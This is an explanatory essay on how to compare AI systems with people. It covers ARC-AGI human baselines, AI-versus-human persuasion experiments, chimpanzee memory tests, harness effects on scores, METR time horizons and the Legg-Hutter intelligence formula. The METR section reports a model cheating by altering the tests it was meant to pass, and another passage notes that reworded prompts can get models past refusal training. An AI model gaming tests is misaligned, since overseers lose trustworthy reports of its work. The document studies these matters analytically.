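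The launch announcement's human scores are even harder to compare across the two puzzle sets. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, but the announcement lists human scores of 98 per cent on the older set and 100 per cent on the newer one in the same row. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the older set's private puzzles, scoring 97 and 98 per cent and together solving every puzzle. The 98 per cent therefore seems to be one person's score, while the 100 per cent comes from a pool of hundreds of people.

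Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, between those two people's scores. The same announcement gives the average on the older set as 64.2 per cent, so the model's score isn't in the middle of the human range. We also don't know how the foundation chose the two people, or whether they were unusually good at puzzles.

Nobody solves coloured grids for a living, so there are no professionals to compare the model with. Chollet and colleagues asked their testers about their occupation, their technical experience and how good they thought they were at puzzles, and found no clear relationship between any of the answers and performance, although individual testers varied a great deal in both speed and accuracy. An "expert" at this task could therefore only mean someone who had already scored well on it.

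### Amateurs, champions and professionals at persuasion

Persuasion does have professionals, as well as champions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with five groups of people, chosen to be progressively harder to beat. Their four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control, and how much further the AI systems moved them:

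| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
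| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 hours more | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 ordinary people, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They did about as well on this task as the best performers in the three-week tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which issues the experiment would use, and the most persuasive of them could win £1,000.

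During the coaching, the debaters argued with the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their results improved by about a point, which was too little to rule out chance.

The AI led random members of the public by 8.2 points and coached debaters by 4.1. The choice of people changes only the size of the AI's lead here, but on ARC-AGI-2 it also changes who wins.

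A few people could still be better than the AI even if their group's average was lower. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, counting the debaters once before coaching and once after. Because a debater held only about 18 conversations and could do well by luck, they adjusted each estimate towards the average of the person's group. The highest of the 318 adjusted estimates was 9.9 points, four below the AI's. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly above the AI's. Chance would produce about 16 such results even if every persuader were as good as the AI, so the three are no evidence that anyone was better.

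The claim is therefore stronger than "better than the average debater", but it doesn't extend to the best persuader alive, because nobody knows who that is. Ratings let us find the strongest chess player and test a machine against her, but persuasion has no worldwide ranking, and someone who excels at it may never enter a competition. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Their human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and an old friend or a family doctor may be more persuasive than either a stranger or a machine.

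The experiments didn't include people with an AI to help them, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-generated text. A debater who consulted the same AI during the conversation and retyped what it wrote would presumably do about as well as the AI, apart from the delay. Anyone who claims that a machine is better than people has to say whether those people may use machines, and the answer matters more as the machines improve.

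### Where the AI's lead came from

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and wait as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

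The longer messages seem to have worked because they contained more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across the different groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. So the AI's advantage at persuading people doesn't make it better at telling them the truth. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

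The unrestricted AI is still better despite the tie, because writing quickly is part of being good at a typed conversation, just as a sorting program's speed is part of being good at sorting. The restricted version is the one that tests whether the AI chooses better arguments than a champion debater, message for message, and nobody has found a difference there.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from the firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers raise money for a living, but they normally do it aloud and in person, so they may have been less effective in a typed chat.

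Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

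### The person inside a definition of human-level AI

Any definition of "human-level" AI also involves a choice of which people to compare machines with, though the choice isn't always stated. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures how many of the jobs people do could be done by machines. When an interviewer asked him when machines would reach human-level intelligence, he changed the question to when AI would be able to do around 80 per cent of jobs at least as well as people do them. He gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2050.

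Nilsson's test compares the machine with a different person for each job. It has to translate as well as translators and keep accounts as well as accountants, who can use their usual dictionaries and spreadsheets. No human could pass, because even a very talented person might reach a professional standard in only five or six occupations, far short of 80 per cent. A machine that only just passed would match the typical worker in most jobs, a range of skills that nobody has ever had. It might still be worse than the best people at every one of those jobs.

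ARC Prize says we will have AGI when there are no tasks left that are easy for humans but hard for AI. This compares the machine with whoever finds the tasks easy. If a puzzle counts as easy once two people out of nine have solved it, the other seven may have failed, and many of them would dispute that it was easy. By this standard, a machine could outperform the average person on every task and still fall short of AGI if a few people could solve something it couldn't.

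A percentile depends on the population used for comparison. Someone who has finished an evening course in Finnish is probably above the 99th percentile of British adults at translating it, because hardly any of the others know the language, but she would come last among professional Finnish translators. A definition that requires a machine to reach the 90th percentile should therefore specify whether the population is all adults, adults who have learned the skill, or people who use it for a living. The choice matters less for common skills such as recognising faces, because nearly everyone has practised them.

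### How wide the human range is

If everyone performed at nearly the same level, it would hardly matter which people we chose. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) describes and rejects one argument that the human range is narrow. According to this argument, the least and most intelligent people have almost identical brains, so human intelligence must cover only a small part of the possible range, and AI will probably surpass the most intelligent people almost as soon as it matches the least intelligent.

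Grace asks us to imagine rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank that takes an afternoon to fix. Someone who builds a car from scratch and gets it to the same crawl may still be two centuries of engineering away from the fast ones. Similarly, the most intelligent people may be better copies of the design everyone shares, with fewer faults, so a machine that matches a badly impaired person does not necessarily have that design.

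She also argues from evolution. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the amount of variation depends on how quickly new mutations appear and how quickly natural selection removes them. We would then see a wide range of abilities whether intelligence was easy or hard to engineer, so we can infer little from that range about how fast machines will cross it.

A reader suggested that computers might also quickly become better copies of one design. Grace replied that the best existing AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to build, so it can't be a flawed copy of a better design. Later results give the reader some support. Chollet and colleagues report that a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at about $20,000. The extra spending raised the same system's score by 12 points,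 a little over half of the 22-point gap between the cheaper run and the better of the two human testers.

The speed at which machines cross the human range is better measured separately for each task. In May 2025 the best models that Chollet and colleagues listed scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Fourteen months later Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, above every estimate of the average tester's score. That was fast, but it covers only one set of puzzles, and Grace's objection still applies to anyone who would have predicted this speed from the similarity of human brains.

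The top and bottom of the human range also depend on whom we include. Grace points out that people can be impaired to any degree, and that some are dead, so AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago. Training and tools keep raising the top.

### Whether "human-level" means anything

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Nilsson's interviewer that human-level intelligence is "a largely meaningless phrase". He thought intelligence was extremely hard to define and even harder to measure. He also argued that all life on Earth has human-level intelligence in one sense, because every species has been evolving for the same length of time and solves the problems that matter to it.

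The obvious reply is to name the people. "Claude Opus 5 solved a larger share of these puzzles than the average tester did" is clear, and anyone with the records can check it. Bentley made similar comparisons when he said that computers surpass us at basic arithmetic and are tremendously bad at most other things we do well. Naming the people doesn't fully define "human-level intelligence", though, because each of these comparisons concerns a single task and "intelligence" is supposed to cover many. Bentley is right that the phrase leaves too much out on its own, but a writer can supply the missing terms, as with "better".

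We don't always need to say exactly which people we mean. If someone says that AI is more persuasive than people in typed conversation between strangers, it matters little whether they mean the public, canvassers or champion debaters, because the AI beat all of them. But someone who says that AI is better than people at ARC-AGI-2 has to say whether they mean the average tester or the whole pool of testers.

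Bentley's argument from evolution relies on an unusual measure of intelligence, which is how well a species survives in its own surroundings. Frogs and people may well score equally on it, but that is no reason to think they would be equal at arithmetic. A computer didn't evolve in any surroundings, so it is unclear what its score would be. Bentley doesn't seem to have used this measure consistently. In the same interview, he wished that researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog and said they had a long way to go.

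## Matching the conditions and scoring the result

Two people can agree on the task and the contestants but name different winners because they test under different conditions or score the results differently. In 2007, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu did so well on a memory test that many people concluded chimpanzees have better memories than humans. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins recalls making the same claim in a 2012 blog post, unaware that the evidence no longer supported it.

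### Ayumu and the students

Inoue and Matsuzawa describe the test in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. Five different numerals between 1 and 9 appeared at random places on a touch screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. White squares then covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order from memory. Someone touching the squares at random would succeed once in 120 tries. At 210 milliseconds, the player has no time to look around the screen and has to take in all the numerals at a glance.

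According to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, nine university students got the order right about 80 per cent of the time at 650 milliseconds, and Ayumu did about as well. At 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu stayed at about 79 per cent. He was faster and more accurate than every student. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average and, like them, did worse as the time got shorter. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

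The researchers wrote that the test compared chimpanzees and humans "under exactly identical conditions". The screen and procedure were the same, but Ayumu had practised and the students hadn't. He began learning the order of the numerals at four, and at about five he started an untimed version of the test in which the numerals disappeared once he touched the first one. The blog cogsci.nl found in the study's supplementary data that he practised four times a day, five or six days a week. In the final comparison he had ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student had one. He did well from the first session, so the other nine can't explain his lead, but his earlier training might.

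Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, tested this explanation on themselves, at the ages of 63 and 33. After practice, both were as accurate as Ayumu at 210 milliseconds. Two people are enough to refute the claim that human memory can't do this. They knew which result would support their argument, but nobody can get four out of five of these trials right just by wanting to. The sample is too small to show how well the average person would do after practice, and the result doesn't show whether people or Ayumu would do better with more than five numerals.

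It also doesn't change the original scores. A trained chimpanzee did beat nine untrained students, but it was a mistake to treat this as a difference in memory between the two species.

Equal practice would have been harder to define, because the students had used numerals since childhood and Ayumu had spent far longer on the screen. Giving both sides the same number of trials would mainly show who improves faster from where they start. Alternatively, each contestant could practise until their score stopped rising, which would show how good each can get. The second method is better for studying the limits of memory, even if it takes one side ten times as long.

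### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a creature knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" probably knows the right form and has made a slip in performance. If she can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because she never learned the language, she lacks the competence.

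Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall or just that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore test them in a way that needs no grip. They put on puppet shows in which an object either rests on a surface or floats in mid-air. Babies stare longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them, so they may know that unsupported things fall even if they can't yet hold on to a rattle.

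An appeal to competence can also become an excuse, because the loser of almost any contest can blame the conditions. The remedy is to identify the obstacle, remove it and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This result made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

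Firestone reports a similar case with machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to answer questions about pairs of shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, or whether one was inside the other, but hardly did better than chance at telling whether they were the same. Firestone thinks this failure reflects a real difference from people that no change of conditions would remove. Those networks are long out of date, but a failure that persists after we remove the obstacles is still better evidence than the first failure.

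Examiners can also be too generous to people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of what humans can do. An examiner who overlooks a person's slip because "she knows that really", but counts the same slip against a program, is comparing the person's competence with the program's performance. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) sets out how to test people properly in such comparisons.

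### Succeeding if the model "tried"

A test can also give a machine too much credit. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that deals with both mistakes. Roughly, a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They don't assume that models have intentions. By their definition, a model is trying to add two numbers if saying that it is adding explains its answer better than any other account of what it is doing.

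They propose to test this by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when we ask for "the sum of" the two numbers. Now suppose the prompt, the text we give the model, begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is. The model correctly prints 57, but it would also print 57 if we asked for 24 + 34. It is following the instruction, so its answer is no evidence that it can add.

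Harding and Sharadin also imagine Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have seen these vases before and memorised which were genuine. Or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which in this batch happen to be the forgeries. A fresh set of vases would expose either method. Researchers ran much the same kind of test on BERT, a language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on simple cues, such as how many words the sentences shared, and it did worse on new examples in which those cues gave the wrong answer.

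To decide whether a model has a capability, an examiner should ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the answers that weren't attempts at the task, and check whether the rest are reliably right under any one set. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. For example, developers often train models to refuse requests for hate speech, but a cleverly worded prompt can still get them to produce it. Harding and Sharadin would say that such a model still has the capability but attempts the task less often.

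Giving two models the same prompt may be unfair, because the prompt may suit one better than the other. Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best and comparing the results. A model would get full marks from a prompt that contains the answers, but the examiner would throw those answers out because the model would be copying.

The procedure has limits, some of which Harding and Sharadin point out. If a model attempts only five questions out of a hundred and gets all five right, we have learned little about the other 95. Their test for trying also requires changes that shouldn't affect the answer. These are hard to find in a task like translation, where rewording the original may change the best translation.

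The search for the best conditions has no natural end. A developer that tries 10,000 prompts on its own model and ten on a rival's will probably find that its own is better, so the examiner also has to match the effort put into the search. The problem is worse with people, whose best conditions might include ten years of coaching.

Someone who only wants to use a system can often avoid this search. Harding and Sharadin allow for narrower claims, in which we hold fixed whatever the user can't change. If an auction house sells only vases that Kevin has memorised, he will do the job well there, although he can't detect forgeries in general.

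### What to match

The cases so far suggest six conditions to check before accepting that one contestant is better than another.

| Condition | An example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A person knows that "sort these words" means alphabetically, but a model sorts number words by value. |
| Practice | Ayumu trained for years, and the students didn't train at all. |
| Time | An AI replies to a debate opponent almost instantly, while a person needs a minute and a half. |
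| Tools | One contestant sorts 256 strings in its head, and the other may run a sorting program. |
| Senses | A program receives an image that is sharp all over, but a person sees sharply only at the centre of their gaze. |
| Motivation | Testers who earn money for each solved puzzle give up early on the hard ones. |

A mismatch in conditions matters only if it could change the result. If a person beats a program at chess despite having less time, we don't need to repeat the match with equal time to know who is better. But when a mismatch favours the winner, we can't tell how much of the win is due to the mismatch.

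Firestone describes two ways to remove a mismatch. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes too small for people to notice can make a program label a picture of a cat as a dog. Some researchers took this as evidence that programs process images very differently from people. But the screen and the eye may lose these changes before the brain can process them. Other researchers therefore put a model of the human retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes they found made the cat look more like a dog to people too, and people who saw the picture only briefly tended to call it a dog.

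The other way is to give people a machine's limitation. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But these programs can only choose from a fixed list of labels, which doesn't include "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, their choices matched the programs' labels more often than chance would predict.

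### When equal treatment is impossible

Sometimes it would be absurd to treat both contestants the same way. A psychologist who wants to compare how rats and adults learn from rewards can't pay them both in dollars. Firestone notes that researchers use water or drugs for rodents, stickers for children, and money or course credit for adults. These rewards are all meant to motivate, although nobody can say exactly how much of one is equivalent to another. One solution is to keep raising each reward until further increases stop improving the score. If both contestants are then doing as well as any reward can make them, their motivation no longer needs to be equal.

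A comparison can be unfair even when people and programs are given identical materials. One team of researchers showed people smaller and smaller patches of a photograph. People recognised the object almost every time until the patch reached a critical size, and then almost never. Programs got worse only gradually on the same patches, and the team concluded that human recognition works in a fundamentally different way. But they had selected the patches by testing people. When another team selected patches by testing programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped suddenly. Treating both sides alike meant selecting each side's patches by testing that side, even though people and programs then saw different patches.

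Practice is harder to match. A large language model has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and an examiner can't remove that training from the model or give it to a person. The examiner can look for tasks that are new to both, as Chollet tried to do with his puzzles. If no such task would serve the purpose, the examiner can state the difference in the claim, and say that the model with its training translates contracts better than Amira with hers.

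### One model and two harnesses

Changing one of these conditions can greatly change a score. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive sequel to Chollet's puzzles, puts the player into unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to explore to find out the rules and how to win (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). To play, a language model needs a harness, software that feeds it the task, manages its memory and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Both scores came out on the same day in September 2026.

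With the first, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. A model using the Standard harness is a bit like someone playing chess by post who forgets everything after each move except what he has written in a notebook, so he may have to work out the same plan again. With the Provider Adapter, he would also remember what he was planning when he made his last move.

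The run with the better memory also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Models like Astra have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with this set to none. That is 34 points above its score in the Standard harness with the setting at maximum. For games solved in both harnesses at the same setting, the adapter runs processed about half as much text and finished more than three times as fast.

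Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, still far ahead of Sol. Sol had also done much better with a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. Tripling Sol's 7.8 per cent would give about 23 per cent.

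There is a good case for using the Standard harness to rank models from different companies, because it doesn't depend on features that only one company provides. Harding and Sharadin's argument counts against it, since the same software can hold one model back more than another. The adapter also seems fairer for a comparison with people, who remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. All of these comparisons test Astra together with a harness, so a claim about "Astra" that leaves out the harness could refer to a score of either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent.

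### Counting success

Scoring can change a result even if the test stays the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates models by a "time horizon". It estimates how long various tasks, many of them in programming, take skilled people. It then fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

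In June 2026 METR published three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A model cheats if, for example, it is asked to write a program that passes certain tests and alters the tests instead. The two larger values are very uncertain, because METR had warned a month earlier, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

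The way we count cheating can change a model's score a lot. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, cheats on 40, and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its success rate is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 75 per cent if we exclude the tasks it cheated on, and 85 per cent if cheating counts as success.

An employer who wanted 100 working programs has 45, so the right score for her is 45 per cent. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would give 75 per cent, because a model that alters the tests isn't trying to write the program. This is reasonable if the model would have done as well on those 40 tasks as on the other 60 if it had worked honestly. But if it cheated because it couldn't do them, the procedure leaves out its failures, and 75 per cent is too high. The examiner could find out by closing the loophole and setting the 40 tasks again.

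The third figure makes sense only if the task was to get a pass mark by any means. Few people want that, just as nobody wants a sorting program that always returns an empty list. People taking an exam also know many unstated rules, such as not to edit the mark scheme. An examiner who wants to count a model's cheating as failure should state such rules in the instructions.

METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success, which are shorter, because a model has to be more reliable to reach them and models are more reliable on shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Imagine two models that are equally likely to succeed or fail at their 50 per cent horizons, which are eight hours for model A and six hours for model B. For model A, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. For model B, it divides the odds by four. An 80 per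 cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so A reaches it at a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon and B at half. The same method gives their horizons for 99 per cent success:

| Success required | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 36 minutes |

Model A is ahead at the 50 per cent success level and model B at the two higher levels. B is more likely to succeed at any task shorter than four and a half hours, and A at any longer one. Someone who can check each answer quickly and try again may be happy with a 50 per cent chance of success. If nobody will notice a mistake until it has done harm, even 99 per cent may be too low.

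METR states a model's horizon in human time, but the horizon alone is not enough to compare the model with people. Skilled people also fail at some tasks that take 11 hours. To say that a model is better than they are at such tasks, we would need to know how often they succeed under the same rules and by the same standard.

### The price of an error

Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoices to pay. Nadia, a clerk, takes 50 hours at £20 an hour and makes 20 mistakes, mostly mistyped amounts that cost £10 each to fix. A program takes one hour, costs £100 and makes four mistakes, but these are worse because it occasionally sends the whole payment to the wrong company.

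If we look only at time, running cost and number of mistakes, the program dominates Nadia. But counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. Nadia costs the firm £1,000 in wages and £200 in mistakes, or £1,200 altogether. The program costs £100 plus four times the price of one of its mistakes:

| Price of one program mistake | Program's total | Nadia's total | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £500 | £1,200 | Program |
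| £275 | £1,200 | £1,200 | Neither |
| £1,000 | £4,100 | £1,200 | Nadia |

The firm's deadline can change the winner again. If the firm pays £60 in late-payment penalties for every hour of delay, Nadia's total rises by £3,000 and the program's by £60. The program is then slightly cheaper, even if each of its mistakes costs £1,000.

The program's mistakes are also rare, so their frequency is hard to measure. If it makes four in one batch of 1,000, its average over many batches could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten. Without the penalties, the price at which Nadia becomes the better choice could then be anywhere from about £110 to £1,000. To narrow this down, the firm would have to run many more invoices through the program, which it might not want to do with real money.

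If the program does average four mistakes per batch, it is cheaper than Nadia whenever its mistakes cost less than £275 each, again leaving out the penalties. A firm that usually recovers misdirected payments within a day and one that usually loses them can both accept this threshold but choose differently, because a mistake costs them different amounts.

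## Combining many tasks into one judgement of intelligence

Suppose an insurer receives claims from abroad. For each claim, somebody has to translate a letter, work out the payment and judge the damage from photographs. A person gets 60 per cent of each kind of task right. A machine does much better on two of them and much worse on the third:

| | Letters | Payments | Photographs | Average | Geometric mean |
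|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68.3 | 55.5 |

Neither dominates the other. The machine has the higher average, but the person has the higher geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores. One very low score greatly lowers the geometric mean.

The insurer can choose between these two ways of combining the scores by looking at the work. If the three kinds of task arrive separately and equally often, the average score is the share of tasks done correctly, and the machine's is higher. But if a claim is settled only when all three steps are right, and mistakes on one step don't affect the others, the share of claims settled is the three scores multiplied together. The person then settles 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent of claims, and the machine only 17.1 per cent.

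The weight given to each task can also change the winner. The plain average gives each task a third of the weight. If photographs get more than about 45 per cent and the other two tasks share the rest equally, the person comes out ahead. The insurer can work out the weights from what mistakes cost. If a mistake in a letter or a payment costs £10, the machine is the better choice as long as a mistake about a photograph costs less than £16.25.

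Even the way we list the tasks affects their weights. If an examiner counts French and German letters as separate tasks, and the machine scores 95 on both, its plain average rises to 75. If the examiner instead splits the photographs into cars, houses and boats, and the machine scores 20 on each, its average falls to 49. The person averages 60 either way, and neither contestant's ability has changed.

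An insurer with claims to settle knows what mistakes cost, and can use those costs as weights when comparing a machine with a person. Someone who asks which of them is more intelligent has no such figures and has to get the weights from somewhere else.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter take the weights from the complexity of each environment. They turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

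Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* in *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Υ(*π*) is the intelligence of the agent *π*, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, *μ*, is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions, such as a game. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, a score between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula multiplies the agent's score in each environment by that environment's weight, 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>, and adds up the results.

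An environment's weight halves with every extra bit in its description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Earning half the possible reward in the first environment therefore adds about 500 times as much to an agent's score as earning all of it in the second.

Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. They give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that tries simple explanations first will tend to do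 well in simple environments, which carry the most weight.

A simple environment can be difficult, and an extremely complicated one can be easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want to reward an agent for guessing sensibly about what kind of environment it is in.

The formula ranks some simple agents as we might expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher, but it would miss the pattern in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time. An agent that also remembers its own recent actions can find that pattern, so it scores higher still. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below the agent with the simple table, because chess takes many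 bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would rank. They point out that much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. An examiner could only estimate the score by testing the agent on a sample of environments.

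### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A game might need only one command in a language made for games but thousands of lines in another. Legg and Hutter therefore must choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language of the programs whose lengths they use to measure the environments.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can change which of two agents comes out ahead. A translator program lets one reference machine run programs written for another, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator to any description. For many purposes this added length hardly matters, but the formula turns lengths into powers of 2, so a 10-bit translator could reduce an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent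 agents as long as the reference machine is simple, but they don't prove this.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights can affect the score. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the full reward for ever and another brings none. They give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight and share the rest among all the others. An agent that makes the right first move then scores more than 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores less than 0.001, regardless of how either performs in the other environments.

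By a similar method, they prove that for any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the formula, but it can score close to the minimum when it uses a badly chosen one. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter himself helped define, is "entirely subjective".

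"Entirely" seems too strong. The proof shows that some weights favour the agent that does nothing, just as some weights favour the person over the machine at the insurer's, but it doesn't show that those weights are as reasonable as any others. Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. We could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. So the formula gives a definite ranking only after somebody has chosen a machine, and they may have to defend that choice.

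We can't use dominance to avoid choosing weights either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents act differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both to that point, then gives full reward forever for the first agent's action and none for the second's. The second agent therefore can't dominate the first, and since a similar environment favours the second, neither dominates the other.

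*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this problem with self-driving cars. No agent dominates AIXI, but nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system would drive far better, which is all a passenger cares about, even though it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

### Averaging over every possible problem

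Giving every problem the same weight, so as not to favour any, doesn't work because of the no-free-lunch theorem. Chollet explains the theorem as the result that any two optimisation methods are equally good on average across every possible problem (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2020, *Human ≠ AGI*).

For example, suppose a light is either on or off in each of three rounds, and a program is given the first two rounds and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. For any first two rounds, one sequence ends with the light on and another with it off, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every program is therefore right for exactly four of the eight sequences. A program that predicts the light will stay as it was in the second round does no better than one that predicts it will change, or one that always predicts "off".

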